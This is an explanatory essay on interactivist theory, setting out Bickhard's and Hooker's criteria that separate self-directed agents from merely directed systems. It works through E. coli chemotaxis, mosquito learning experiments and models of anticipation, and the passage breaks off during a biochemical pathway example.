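# How to tell a self-directed agent from a merely directed system: the interactivist criteria

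## What interactivism means by a self-directed agent

Interactivism is the theory that life and mind both consist in the organised interaction of a system with its environment. An account of what a creature knows therefore has to start from what it can do and what it expects to result. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, began the theory in the 1970s. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, two philosophers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, developed a variant they call interactivist-constructivist and gave the theory its notion of a self-directed agent.

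A self-directed agent anticipates how its interactions with the world will go, evaluates them using its own signals, and changes how it acts based on both. A merely directed system also reaches certain outcomes, often very reliably, but it does not revise how it acts to reach them. On Hooker's account, a mosquito looking for blood is merely directed, while a hunting cheetah is self-directed. Both animals find food, so the difference must lie in how they find it.

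### The main texts

Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, traces the theory to his own work of 1973, which modelled an organism and its environment as two abstract machines, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. If the organism's machine ends up in a particular final state, it has in effect detected something about its environment, because only some environments would have led it to that state. In 1980 he added anticipation. An agent needs some indication of what it could do next, which can be true or false. For example, an indication that it could open the fridge is false if the agent is in the middle of a forest. By 1983 he had moved to dynamical systems theory, because the abstract machines could not capture timing, and in 1993 he published an account of how things can come to go well or badly *for* a physical process.

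Christensen and Hooker's joint papers on the subject start in 1998. In *An interactivist-constructivist approach to intelligence* (2000), they described self-directedness as a system's capacity to steer itself through its world, matching its dealings with the environment to what it needs to stay viable. *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, which they published the same year, argued that intelligence emerges as self-directedness increases. Their central text is *Self-directed agents* (2001), which some reference lists date to 2002. Christensen continued alone for a while, paying more attention to brains and evolution, and in 2009 Hooker restated the whole position in *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, published in *Synthese*. That paper is the most convenient source for definitions because it numbers the capacities and separates terms that the literature often conflates.

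### Autonomy, from the candle flame to the cell

The theory's notion of autonomy starts from thermodynamics and has little to do with the engineering sense of working without an operator. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) distinguishes two ways a thing can be stable. An atom persists, even in isolation, until something hits it hard enough to break it up. A flame lasts only while matter and energy flow through it, and it goes out if sealed off. Physicists say that it is far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Living things are stable in the same way as a flame. Every process uses up energy that could do work, so a finite system must take in usable energy and get rid of waste to keep its processes running.

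Some processes of this kind depend entirely on outside upkeep, like a chemical reaction in a vat that pumps keep supplied. A candle flame does part of the upkeep itself. Its heat keeps the temperature above the combustion point, melts the wax so that it can climb the wick, vaporises it there, and creates a current of air that brings oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant. But unlike a hungry animal, which looks for food, a flame cannot switch to another process when the wax runs low. Hooker points out that a flame that is dying down also does not cause more oxygen and vapour to flow in and revive it.

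A cell differs from the flame in two respects. First, it has more than one way of maintaining itself and switches between them as conditions change. Bickhard's standard example is a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises and tumbles when the concentration falls (though such gradient following proves little about self-direction). By switching, the bacterium keeps maintaining itself through changes that would put out a flame. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, meaning that the system maintains its own capacity to maintain itself. Second, the cell rebuilds itself. It regenerates all its components from simple chemicals that come in through its membrane, including the machinery that takes in the chemicals and does the rebuilding.

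Hooker defines a system as autonomous when its own organisation enables it to acquire usable energy from the environment and use that energy to replace what has run down, repair or avoid damage, and sustain the processes that do all this. This involves an internal cycle, in which metabolism runs from deficit or damage to replenishment and repair, and an external one, in which the organism goes from deficit to search, eating, satiety, and back to deficit as it uses up the food. The two cycles have to mesh, since food is useful only if it arrives in a form the metabolism can handle, when and where it is needed. It follows that most of the regulation happens on the system's side of the boundary. Hooker's example is that birds organise twigs into nests, while twigs have no tendency to organise nests or birds. An autonomous system is therefore also a whole in a stronger sense than most physical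 objects are. Cutting a cell in two, unlike splitting a crystal, does not usually produce two of the same thing.

Bickhard and Hooker use "autonomy" somewhat differently. Bickhard treats it as a graded hierarchy with the flame at the lowest level, though neither author would call the flame self-directed. Hooker reserves the term for living systems, among which he first includes many business firms, cities and nations. Later in the same paper he says only that some cities and institutions may qualify. He excludes hearts, swamps and tennis clubs. His shifting position on firms could matter a good deal to readers who want to apply the criteria to organisations.

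Bickhard and Hooker also distinguish their notion from autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that living systems are systems that produce themselves. Bickhard objects that its basic definition leaves out the system's relations to its environment and makes autonomy all-or-nothing, with no room for learning. Hooker objects that it focuses on closed loops inside the organism, whereas animals succeeded by becoming more open. Carnivores take in complex molecules ready-made, and humans depend on their food for many amino acids. In exchange, they have gained far more ways of finding food, escaping danger and adjusting their metabolism to the task. Hooker looks for the origin of mind in this growth in what an organism can do with its surroundings and how far it can regulate what it does, with self-direction as one stage of that growth.

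Hooker conceded in 2009 that the usual mathematics cannot express autonomy. That mathematics represents a system as a point moving through a space of possible states, along a path fixed by differential equations. In such a model a metabolic cycle and a pendulum can come out as equivalent oscillators, although only the metabolic cycle regenerates the system it runs in. Someone judging whether a system is autonomous therefore has to find out how its processes support one another, because an exact record of its states over time would not be enough.

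### Modulation, regulation and control

The account so far relies heavily on the term "regulation", which Hooker distinguishes in an endnote from a weaker notion and a stronger one. To explain these distinctions, this report uses its own symbols, with *u* for an input, *y* for an output, and *r* for a reference value.

- **Modulation** is influencing the output by varying some input: *y* changes because *u* does.
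- **Regulation** is producing a dynamic equilibrium by responding to changes in the output, typically through negative feedback. Here *u* depends on *y*, in such a way that *y* settles again after a disturbance.
- **Control** requires in addition that a norm fix the equilibrium, in the form of a reference signal that the controller can access. The response then depends on the departure from it, *r* − *y*.

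A tap modulates the flow of water. A lake with an outlet regulates its level, because a higher level drives more water out until inflow and outflow balance again, but nothing in the lake represents the right level. Hunger in an animal is closer to control. In Hooker's description, hunger measures how far blood sugar has departed from the level at which the feeding cycle closes, and it triggers the hunt. Satiety registers the return to that level and ends the hunt.

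Hooker says that an autonomous system typically modulates itself in some respects, regulates itself in others, and *may* control itself where norm signals are present. Much of life relies on regulation alone, without control. Even control is not enough for self-direction. A room thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference, but it never changes how it does this, however badly it heats the room. So finding a feedback loop with a set point in a biological or artificial system does not show that the system directs itself.

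### The three capacities

Primitive living systems respond to their environment in stereotyped ways, while more sophisticated ones shape their behaviour to suit the circumstances. Hooker breaks this shaping down into three capacities, and an organism that has them together is self-directed:

1. It anticipates the process of interaction as it unfolds.
2. It evaluates the interaction by means of normative signals, such as hunger or pain, which register that things are going well or badly for it.
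3. It modifies the interaction in the light of the anticipation and the evaluation, so as to complete the cycles that keep it going.

The words "in the light of" tie the third item to the other two. An animal whose hunting changed only because its legs had grown longer would be modifying its interaction, but not in the light of its expectations or failures. Hooker describes one organisation in which expectation and evaluation feed into what the animal does next. He does not present the capacities as successive tests, and anyone who uses them that way adds a procedure to the theory and may miss the connection between them.

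According to Hooker, such organisms are *directed* because their organisation steers interaction towards what keeps them alive, and *self*-directed because the steering happens mainly inside them. *Self-directed Agents* contrasts self-direction with reactive processes that the agent cannot modify. Something beyond the agent may still modify them, such as adaptation across a population or an external designer, and this can be called outside modification. For example, a population of mosquitoes can evolve a better way of finding hosts over many generations without any individual mosquito improving its own method.

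Hooker's example of an animal that fails the criteria is the mosquito. In his account, it searches for blood by reacting to whatever chemical gradient it meets. It cannot foresee how the search will end and does not assess what the search does for its own upkeep, so it cannot change how it searches. The bumblebee passes at a simple level because it learns which flowers currently give the best nectar by evaluating the results of its visits. The cheetah passes easily. It picks out young or weak prey, uses cover while stalking, and exploits the side to which a fleeing animal tends to dodge. These verdicts rest on zoological research, including a 1995 review for the mosquito and a 1974 book for the cheetah, so new findings about an animal could overturn its verdict without changing the criteria.

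Self-direction comes in degrees. According to *Self-directed Agents*, a bumblebee manages variation in one or a few dimensions, whereas a hunter may have to vary its strategy with the type of prey, the condition of the ground and its own hunger. Hooker names three ways an animal's powers of anticipation can grow: how distant in the past or future an event can be and still shape its present action, how finely its norm signals distinguish one kind of success or failure from another, and how complex a set of relationships it can act upon. Christensen came to put more weight on integration. The central hypothesis of his 2002 to 2004 project at the KLI, an Austrian research institute, *Self-Directedness, Learning and the Evolution of Intelligent Agents*, was that flexible behaviour in complex surroundings requires processes for managing several streams of information together. Christensen (2004),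 in *Self-directedness, integration and higher cognition*, argued that more complex sensing and movement create pressure for such higher-order control. If he is right, the degree of self-direction depends on how well the capacities work together as well as on how strong each one is.

A system can be self-directed without choosing its own ends, because setting new goals is not one of the three capacities. *Self-directed Agents* says that self-directed agents can improve their performance relative to goals and can "in certain instances" construct new ones. The bumblebee is self-directed, although it cannot extend the norms it works with. A young cheetah, by contrast, starts with hunger as its norm and, after enough failed hunts, acquires another about how close it must get before it breaks cover.

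### Two questions to keep apart

Hooker argues that every autonomous system is an agent, and that the single cell is the elementary case. He defines a will as the capacity to do work in relation to the self whose will it is, so a cell that opens an ion gate to preserve itself is literally exercising a will. Only multicellular organisms with enough central integration are also self-directed.

| System | Is it an agent? | Is it self-directed? |
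|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | No |
| Single cell | Yes, an elementary one | No |
| Mosquito | Yes | No |
| Bumblebee | Yes | Yes, in a simple form |
| Cheetah | Yes | Yes, powerfully |

Hooker's vocabulary makes the two questions easy to confuse. He writes that autonomous systems are inherently anticipative and normatively self-evaluated, but he means this in a weaker sense that does not give the cell two of the three capacities from the start. A cell's action anticipates in the sense that each step occurs only because it belongs to a sequence that ends in regeneration. Hooker borrows this idea from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and admits that it would include a polymer without the further requirement of autonomy. The cell's only measure of success is whether it goes on living. Neither sense requires the cell to register how an interaction is going and change how it acts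 as a result, as self-direction does. One therefore has to ask which sense is meant when someone reports that a bacterium "anticipates" or "evaluates".

Conversely, anything self-directed by Hooker's definition is also an agent that keeps itself in existence, because the third capacity is directed at completing the cycles of an autonomous system. The definition would exclude a machine that anticipated, evaluated and revised its conduct but did nothing to sustain itself. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to exclude it.

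## How a system can follow a gradient and remember without being self-directed

On Hooker's account, a single cell is an agent but does not direct itself. This claim needs some defending, because many bacteria use a memory to swim towards food, and using memory to reach a goal looks much like self-direction. *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the human gut, illustrates the difference well. Biologists have measured its swimming so closely that they can describe most of its method in one line of arithmetic.

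### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims by turning some six helical filaments. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they work as a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path called a run. When they turn clockwise, each works independently and the cell tumbles without getting anywhere. It then runs again in a new, more or less random direction. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, put the average run at about 1 second and the average tumble at about 0.1 seconds. In 1972, he and a colleague tracked single cells under a microscope. One track, which Lecuit reprints in *Cellular Motility*, shows a cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres a second.

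The cell gets closer to food because its runs vary in length. Without this variation, runs and tumbles would only make it wander. If a run happens to carry the cell towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, the run lasts longer than usual. If it carries the cell the other way, the run has its ordinary length. The cell therefore spends more time travelling towards the attractant, although it never picks a direction.

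For this to work, something in the cell has to register whether the concentration is rising. The cell does this by comparing concentrations over time. Berg explains that comparing its front with its back would not help, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would seem favourable. To find out how far back the comparison reaches, experimenters fixed cells to a glass surface by the stub of one filament, gave them very short pulses of attractant from a pipette, and recorded which way they turned. For about 1 second after a pulse, cells spent more time than usual turning counterclockwise, the direction that produces runs. For the next 3 seconds they spent less time than usual turning counterclockwise, and the total decrease was as large as the earlier increase.

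It follows that the past second counts in favour of running and the 3 seconds before it count against. If the weights within each period were even, which simplifies the measured curve, the quantity that sets the length of a run would be:

*d* = (average concentration over the past second) − (average concentration over the 3 seconds before that)

In a uniform solution, *d* is zero at any concentration. If the concentration rises steadily by *k* units a second, the two averages lie 2 seconds apart and *d* = 2*k*. The cell therefore responds to the concentration's rate of change, not its level.

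The memory behind the subtraction is chemical. Enzymes add methyl groups to the cell's receptors and remove them, and this process lags behind changes in what the receptors have bound. In mutants that lack two of the enzymes, the 3-second dip disappears, so methylation provides the record of the recent past. A small pulse stops affecting the cell after about 4 seconds.

A simplified example shows how much the cell gains from this. Suppose it can move only up or down a single line, at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds going up the gradient and 1.0 second going down. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres a second. In general, for speed *v* and run times *T*₊ and *T*₋:

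drift = *v* × (*T*₊ − *T*₋) / (*T*₊ + *T*₋)

This ignores tumbles, and adding 0.1 seconds for each one lowers the result to about 3.7. Real cells probably do worse, because in three dimensions most runs point partly sideways, and jostling by water molecules can turn a cell by up to 90 degrees within 10 seconds. Berg reported a simulation of 100 cells over 10 minutes each that included these effects. The average drift was 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of swimming speed.

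This mechanism can get a population of bacteria to its food, but nothing in it would make a cell better at judging its runs with experience.

### History as an input and history as evidence

Two weather forecasters compare today's barometer reading with yesterday's and predict rain whenever the pressure has fallen. The second also records whether her forecasts were right, and when she finds that falling pressure has been a poor guide in her valley, she starts to give more weight to the wind. Both forecasters use the past, but only the second uses it to find out whether her method works.

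The two forecasters differ in whether their response rule changes. A response rule determines what a system does, given what it senses and remembers. It has the form *a* = *f*(*s*, *h*), where *s* is what the system senses now, *h* is what it remembers, *a* is what it does, and *f* is the rule. The first forecaster's *h* changes daily, but *f* stays the same. A judgement of how things went changes the second forecaster's *f* to a new rule *f*′, so the same readings can then lead to a different forecast. Hooker's third capacity requires the second kind of change, because it involves changing conduct in the light of an evaluation.

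*E. coli* resembles the first forecaster. Berg describes a 1974 experiment that used an enzyme to generate an attractant throughout a solution, so that its concentration rose everywhere at once. All the cells' runs became longer, whichever way the cells were heading, even though their swimming had not caused the increase. Berg adds that a cell keeps comparing concentrations whether it is running or tumbling. The cell therefore keeps a record of its surroundings but not of what it was doing when they changed. This means it has no interaction history, in the sense of a record of what it did and what followed, and it cannot learn that some way of swimming has worked.

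An animal can also mistake a lucky change for the result of its own actions, so this mistake does not disqualify a system from being self-directed. But the bacterium's memory cannot store the information it would need to do better, and that counts against it.

### Can any learner be redescribed as a fixed rule?

There is a serious objection to this. Suppose an insect approaches a smell whenever a number *w* stored in its brain is above zero, and *w* drops each time the smell comes with a blow. After a few blows, the insect stays away. We can say that its rule has changed from "approach" to "avoid", but we can equally say that its rule was always "approach if *w* is above zero, and lower *w* after a blow", and that only its memory has changed.

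The same move works for any learner. Everything about the rule *f* that experience can alter can be counted as part of the memory, giving an enlarged memory *m*. The learner then has a single rule *F*, with *a* = *F*(*s*, *m*), and another rule for updating *m*, and neither ever changes. On this description, the second forecaster has always followed the rule "use whichever method has scored best". Memory can also be counted as part of the rule. A change in methylation alters how a bacterium responds to a given dose of aspartate, so one could call it a new rule and say that *E. coli* revises its rule every few seconds. If the line between rule and memory is only a choice of description, then so is the distinction between a directed and a self-directed system. The problem has practical consequences, since a language model can improve during a conversation while its weights stay fixed.

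The objection is mathematically correct, so I do not think a better definition of "rule" can answer it. Requiring the change to last a long time does not help either, since a fixed rule can draw on a very old memory.

A more promising reply is that two systems can behave identically and still be organised differently inside, and that the criteria are about organisation. Whether a system has a separate process that registers outcomes and alters later behaviour is a causal question, which one can investigate by blocking the signal through which outcomes have their effect while leaving the senses and the means of action alone. If the system revises its behaviour in response to outcomes, it should keep its current behaviour but stop improving. A system that only uses its history as an input to a fixed rule doesn't improve in this way to begin with, and blocking its memory should make its present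 behaviour worse immediately.

The objector can redescribe this experiment's result too, as a fixed rule with one part of its memory frozen. But to do so, the objector has to single out a part of the memory that outcomes change and that current behaviour doesn't need, and so accepts the distinction under another name.

Vinauger, Lahondère and colleagues (2018), in *Modulation of Host Learning in Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes*, ran a test very close to this one on *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue. They put females one at a time into small tubes and exposed them to an odour while a laboratory shaker vibrated the tube for 30 seconds, with a force chosen to match a person slapping their arm. They repeated this ten times for each female, at 2-minute intervals. A day later she flew up a Y-shaped tunnel and chose between an arm with the odour and an arm without it. Untrained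 mosquitoes flew towards the smell of human skin, but trained ones were indifferent to it. Mosquitoes that had received the same odours and shaking at unrelated times were still attracted, so neither the shaking nor familiarity with the smell explains the change. Mosquitoes trained with octenol, a compound in the scent of mammals, avoided it about as strongly as untrained mosquitoes avoided the repellent DEET at 40%.

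Vinauger and colleagues then interfered with a receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger that insects use in learning from bad experiences. In separate groups of mosquitoes, they injected a blocking drug, suppressed the receptor's gene, or edited the gene. All these groups learned poorly or not at all, but they flew at normal speed and were still attracted to carbon dioxide and human odour. Trained mosquitoes with the edited gene went towards human scent just as untrained ones did, so they still searched for a host but experience no longer corrected the search.

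The result has two weaknesses as a test. First, mosquitoes with the suppressed or edited gene were less easily roused by odours, so the interference affected more than learning. But mosquitoes given the drug did not have this problem and still learned badly. Second, dopamine changes how the mosquito's brain responds to smells, and in recordings it made octenol in particular stand out more from other odours. Some of the poor learning could therefore come from not smelling clearly. I would not put much weight on this, because the mosquitoes only had to tell an odour from plain air.

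The blocking test has a more general limitation, because the same signal can both drive behaviour and evaluate it. Hunger does both in a cheetah, so if an experimenter blocks it, the animal may stop hunting, which would not show whether it learns from failure. A positive result on the test is therefore good evidence of self-correction, but a negative result is much weaker evidence against it.

### Why methylation is the hard case

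Methylation is a change inside the bacterium that lasts a few seconds. It depends on what the cell has encountered, alters its response to what comes next, and helps it reach food. Someone could find some support for calling this self-correction in Berg's vocabulary. He describes the cell as trying to decide whether life is getting "better" or "worse", and suggests "happiness" as a name for the internal signal that governs its runs.

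In the blocking test, removing the methylating enzymes fairly clearly disables the cell's present steering, rather than just stopping that steering from improving. Without the enzymes, the second term of the simplified formula vanishes, leaving *d* equal to the average concentration over the past second. That average is large in any rich solution, whether the cell is heading up or down the gradient, so the mutant cannot make the comparison it needs to steer.

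Methylation follows the state of the receptors, so two cells exposed to the same sequence of concentrations will make the same adjustment, even if one swam well and the other badly. Similarly, the human eye becomes more sensitive in a dark room because little light is coming in, whether or not the person is succeeding at what they are trying to do. This kind of adaptation keeps a sensor within its useful range, but it does not measure what the system has achieved.

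One can still insist that a rise in aspartate is good news for the cell and that *d* is therefore an evaluation. Even if we grant this, *d* affects only how long the current run lasts. To count as revising its way of acting, the cell would have to do something further, such as adopting longer runs in general after a period in which long runs had led to food, and keeping to them the next time it met the same conditions. Nothing in the mechanism Berg describes could do that. (Chemotaxis driven by a cell's own metabolism is a closer call, because the signal there reflects what a chemical has done for the cell.)

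### Does Hooker's mosquito fail the test?

The dopamine experiment already casts some doubt on Hooker's verdict on the mosquito. He calls its search for blood "unmodifiable" based on several factual claims about how it searches, and biologists have since investigated most of them.

**The search is more than a local response.** In *A persistent behavioral state enables sustained predation of humans by mosquitoes*, Sorrells, Pandey and colleagues (2022) bred *Aedes aegypti* in which red light activates the nerve cells that detect carbon dioxide. This let them mimic a person's breath and end it instantly, without moving any air. After a 5-second pulse, females walked, flew and probed with their mouthparts more than usual, and took about 15 minutes to calm down. They were also more likely to feed on a blood substitute, even when the experimenters waited 14 minutes after the pulse to heat it.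 Heat alone had an effect for only about a minute. Females that had fed on blood four days earlier did not respond to the pulse, and males, which do not drink blood, responded only briefly.

A mosquito in this state is acting on a chemical that is no longer there, so Hooker's phrase "local responses to chemical gradients" is too narrow. Its memory also reaches about two hundred times further back than *E. coli*'s. But this does not make it self-directed. The pulse puts the female into a state in which she reacts more strongly to warmth, and a later blood meal prevents that state from arising. The experiments did not require her to notice that a search had gone badly and then search differently. Sorrells and colleagues found a long-lasting input to the mosquito's response rule, but the rule itself could still be fixed.

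**The search is modifiable.** The learning experiments contradict Hooker directly. Vinauger and colleagues also found that mosquitoes trained against the smell of rats preferred the smell of chickens, whereas untrained ones liked both equally. Trained mosquitoes landed less often on a blood feeder scented with octenol, but those that landed probed as readily as on an unscented one, so learning had little influence once a mosquito had arrived. The insects also could not learn to avoid chicken odour or certain single compounds, including lactic acid.

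A defender of Hooker could object that the mosquitoes in the tubes had no influence on the shocks. They learned that a smell goes with a shock, which is not quite the same as learning that their own action turned out badly. I think this is a fair criticism of the experiment taken alone. An earlier study meets it, at least in part, because its mosquitoes learned from meals they had taken themselves. Chilaka, Perkins and Tripet (2012), in *Visual and olfactory associative learning in the malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, let females of Africa's main malaria mosquito feed through membranes that differed in quality, or on blood that differed in palatability, and paired the better and worse meals with different patterns and smells. The mosquitoes quickly learned which cues went with the good meals and remembered them for up to three days.

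Another possible defence is that mosquitoes learn only *which* smells to follow, while their method of following them stays the same. This may well be true, but Hooker's bumblebee passes merely by learning which flowers to visit, and he says that it cannot modify its learning strategy. A mosquito that learns which cues promise good blood is doing much the same thing, so if it fails, the bumblebee should fail too.

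**A fixed rule can describe a second of flight.** The most recent evidence might seem to favour Hooker. Zuo, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting mosquito flight behavior using Bayesian dynamical systems learning*, filmed *Aedes aegypti* in three dimensions around black spheres, sources of carbon dioxide, and a human volunteer. (The "learning" in the title is statistical, and refers to fitting the model to the data.) In their model a mosquito's acceleration depends only on its present position and velocity, plus random noise:

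d*v*/d*t* = *f*(*r*, *v*) + noise

This equation includes no memory, and it describes thousands of flight paths with fewer than 30 parameters. The model reproduces how mosquitoes fly past a dark object, slow down near carbon dioxide, and circle a target that has both cues. With its forces rescaled, it also predicted fairly well how mosquitoes would gather around the head of a volunteer in a black hood.

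This is an impressive success for a fixed rule, but over a very short time. In the first experiment with a volunteer, the average track lasted 0.9 seconds. The air was still, and the cameras could not follow mosquitoes that landed or fed, which is when they would learn whether their search had succeeded. The model also pools many individuals and treats *f* as constant. If a slap changed how a mosquito flew the next day, *f* would differ, but one would have to fit the model separately to trained and untrained insects to see it. As far as I can tell, Zuo and colleagues did not set out to test this, and one would expect their results whether or not mosquitoes learn between flights.

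So the example fails, at least for the two species tested, but the criterion still stands. Hooker asked the right question about the mosquito but inferred the wrong answer from how mechanical its search looks. It is less clear how much mosquitoes use this ability outside the laboratory. According to *Individual experience affects host choice in malaria vector mosquitoes*, most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, though in a field study *Culex* mosquitoes tended to feed on the kind of host that had attracted them before. Some of the roughly 3,500 mosquito species may still fit Hooker's description.

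If a mosquito counts as self-directed because it avoids a smell after a few blows, then the simplest grade of self-direction is little more than associative learning, and a great many insects will have it. Hooker could require richer anticipation than an association between a smell and a blow, but he would then have to reconsider the bumblebee. *E. coli* is a safer choice than the mosquito as a clear example of a system that is directed but not self-directed.

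## How to judge whether a system anticipates

In Hooker's basic definition, to anticipate is to act now in relation to some future state, event or process. The future event can't yet cause anything, so something in the system has to stand in for it. This definition is easy to meet. On a generous reading, even a supermarket door that slides open as a customer approaches meets it, because the door opens in relation to an arrival that is still a second away.

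The first of Hooker's three capacities demands more than the definition does, because it requires an organism to anticipate the process of *interaction*, including the results of its own actions. The door lacks this capacity, since nothing in it represents what will happen after it opens. To judge whether a system anticipates, we therefore have to establish what its present action depends on and whether its expectations include what its own actions will bring about.

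### A pursuer with a delay

A chase shows what prediction adds to quick reactions. Suppose a target runs in a straight line at 10 metres a second, and the pursuer takes 0.1 seconds to turn what it sees into movement. If it aims at the place where it sees the target, it aims at where the target was 0.1 seconds ago:

lag = speed × delay = 10 × 0.1 = 1 metre

Faster reactions shrink this error without removing it. With a delay of 0.02 seconds the pursuer would still aim 20 centimetres behind. Prediction can remove the error altogether. If *x* is the position the pursuer sees, *v* the velocity it works out from recent positions, and *τ* the delay, it can use the rule:

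aim = *x* + *vτ*

This works perfectly until the target turns. After a right-angled turn, the pursuer goes on extrapolating along the old path for 0.1 seconds. By then its aim is 1 metre too far along that path and the target has gone 1 metre to the side, so they are √2, or about 1.4, metres apart. The pursuer that doesn't predict is never more than 1 metre out during the same turn. (These figures assume that the predicting pursuer reads the new velocity as soon as the delay has passed.)

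| What the target does | Error when aiming at the last seen position | Error when extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| Runs straight | 1 m behind | None |
| Turns at a right angle | At most 1 m | Up to 1.4 m |
| Stops dead | Shrinks from 1 m to nothing | Up to 1 m beyond the target |

A system's mistakes are better evidence of whether it anticipates than its successes. A system that only reacts, however fast, would have nothing to make it aim beyond a target that has stopped. If a system does aim beyond it, something in the system represented movement that never happened. An observer has to check where the system was aiming, since a heavy animal may run past a stopped target simply because it can't brake.

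Like every predictor, the rule *x* + *vτ* uses only what has already been seen, so one could call it a reaction to the past. It still differs from plain feedback because its result represents a position the target has not yet reached, and can be wrong about that position. But it predicts only the target's position, and the prediction is the same whatever the pursuer does.

### How far ahead, and how complex a pattern

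Two of Hooker's three measures of anticipation matter here: a system's interactive time window and its modulatory reach (the order of the relationships it can modulate). The third measure, the articulation of the system's norms, belongs with evaluation.

The interactive time window is the stretch of past and future whose events can shape what the system does now. Its past side is fairly easy to measure by varying the gap between an event and the response. It is about 4 seconds for *E. coli* and at least 14 minutes for a mosquito that has met a puff of carbon dioxide. But a long memory is not enough for anticipation, since even a car door can keep a dent for twenty years. Dodig-Crnkovic points out in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems* that many physical systems retain traces of their past, and that living systems differ in using memory to anticipate.

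To measure the future side of the window, an experimenter has to keep the present the same and vary what follows. Suppose two groups of animals hear the same tone, and food arrives 10 seconds later for one group and 60 seconds later for the other. If, after training, each group goes to the feeder shortly before its food is due, their windows reach at least that far ahead. The same tone can't explain the difference unless the animals have learned what follows it.

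Hooker illustrates modulatory reach with a frog and a bird. The frog can only pick out small flying objects nearby as food, while the bird can distinguish how different species of insect behave on different kinds of tree, at different times of day, after rain, and through the seasons. In an endnote, he ties the order of a relationship to the smallest number of elements needed to detect it. For example, suppose that insects gather on oaks on wet days and on pines on dry days, and that half the days are wet. Neither the kind of tree nor the weather alone predicts whether a tree has insects, but together they predict it perfectly. If a bird can't see or hear the insects from where it starts but still finds them more than half the time, it must be responding to the combination.

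The width of a system's anticipation (how much it takes into account) can vary independently of its reach (how far ahead it looks). A tennis player returning a serve looks less than a second ahead but may take in the server's grip, stance and toss. An animal that starts to store food when the days shorten may be responding only to day length, months before it needs the food.

### From seeing a bear to rehearsing an escape

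Hooker also describes several ways in which a system can widen its time window. He does not number them, but they run roughly from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. **Distal perception** is sensing things at a distance, as sight does. An animal that sees a bear running towards it has information about something it will only meet later. Hooker calls action driven by such perception the root form of anticipation.
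2. **Conditioning** uses memory. Regular sequences in the animal's dealings with its surroundings give rise to expectancies, and Hooker's very simple example is a reflex that loses its sensitivity.
3. **Emulation** is the imitation, inside the nervous system, of how a movement will unfold.
4. **Rehearsal without action** uses imagination to explore what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.

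The first step requires so little that it conflicts with Hooker's own verdicts. Mosquitoes anticipate in the root sense, because they steer by dark objects that they see from a distance, as the flight recordings by Zuo and colleagues showed. Yet Hooker says that a mosquito has no mechanism for anticipating the outcome of its search. He can hold both views only if self-direction requires more than the root form of anticipation. It should require more, because an expectation that doesn't depend on what the agent does can't show that the agent has done the wrong thing.

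Emulation meets this stricter standard. Hooker takes the idea from the philosopher Rick Grush. Suppose a hand moves towards a cup at 2 metres a second, and the brain receives news of its position 0.1 seconds late. The hand is then already 20 centimetres further on than the senses report, and a brain that waited for them would brake too late. Hooker explains that in many organisms the neural systems involved in movement learn to emulate tasks such as reaching and grasping, and so can supply a suitable signal sooner than sensory feedback could. In symbols, if *x* is the estimated state of the hand and *u* is the command that goes to the muscles, an emulator *F* works out the next state:

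*x*(next) = *F*(*x*, *u*)

The important term is *u*, which makes an emulator's forecast change when the agent is about to do something different. The pursuer's velocity rule has no corresponding term. The emulator's forecast is an expectation about an interaction, although on a very short timescale. It need not be a sign of sophisticated thought, since Hooker notes that control engineers widely use the same technique.

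If an emulator can run while the muscles stay idle, the agent can rehearse actions without performing them. Hooker thinks this partial separation from the immediate situation lets the agent plan and resolve conflicts between goals, because it can compare possible outcomes. Christensen offers some support for treating the step from movement to thought as gradual. He argues that the kind of integration found in motor adaptation also occurs in conceptual learning, and that for the motor system, using a tool is not fundamentally different from controlling an arm. An animal would provide good evidence of rehearsal if it took the better of two new routes on its first attempt, when nothing it could sense at the time revealed which was better.

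### Rosen's predictive models

Hooker borrows from and criticises Robert Rosen's theory of anticipation. Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2nd ed., 2012; first published 1985) begins with a problem about causation. Strictly speaking, an anticipatory system's present change of state depends on future circumstances, which science rules out because causes don't come after their effects. Rosen's solution is that organisms contain predictive models of themselves and their surroundings, and use the predictions to control what they do now. These models exist in the present, so no cause has to come after its effect.

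Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, set out what such a model has to do. Let *b* be a state of the world, *T* the change it undergoes over some interval, *ε* the encoding of a world state in the model, and *M* the change that the model goes through. (They use a different letter for the last.) The model predicts correctly when:

*ε*(*T*(*b*)) = *M*(*ε*(*b*))

The equation means that letting the world move on and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then running the model. In the chase, *b* is the target's position and velocity, *T* moves the target on by 0.1 seconds, and *M* is the sum *x* + *vτ*. The equation holds while the target runs straight and fails when it turns. *M* must finish before *T* does, because a forecast that takes as long as the event is useless. The system must also act on the predictions, and the model must help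 to preserve something about the system, such as its organisation.

Very simple chemistry can come close to meeting these conditions. One of Rosen's own examples is forward activation, in which a substance early in a chain of reactions speeds up a later one. *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) works through a chain in which three enzymes turn substance A₀ into A₁, then A₂, then A₃. The environment sets the amount of A₀, which also adjusts the third enzyme so that A₂ stays at a fixed level. With *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ for the enzymes' rates and *S* for the desired level, A₂ holds steady if as much of it forms as disappears:

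*k*₂[A₁] = *k*₃*S*

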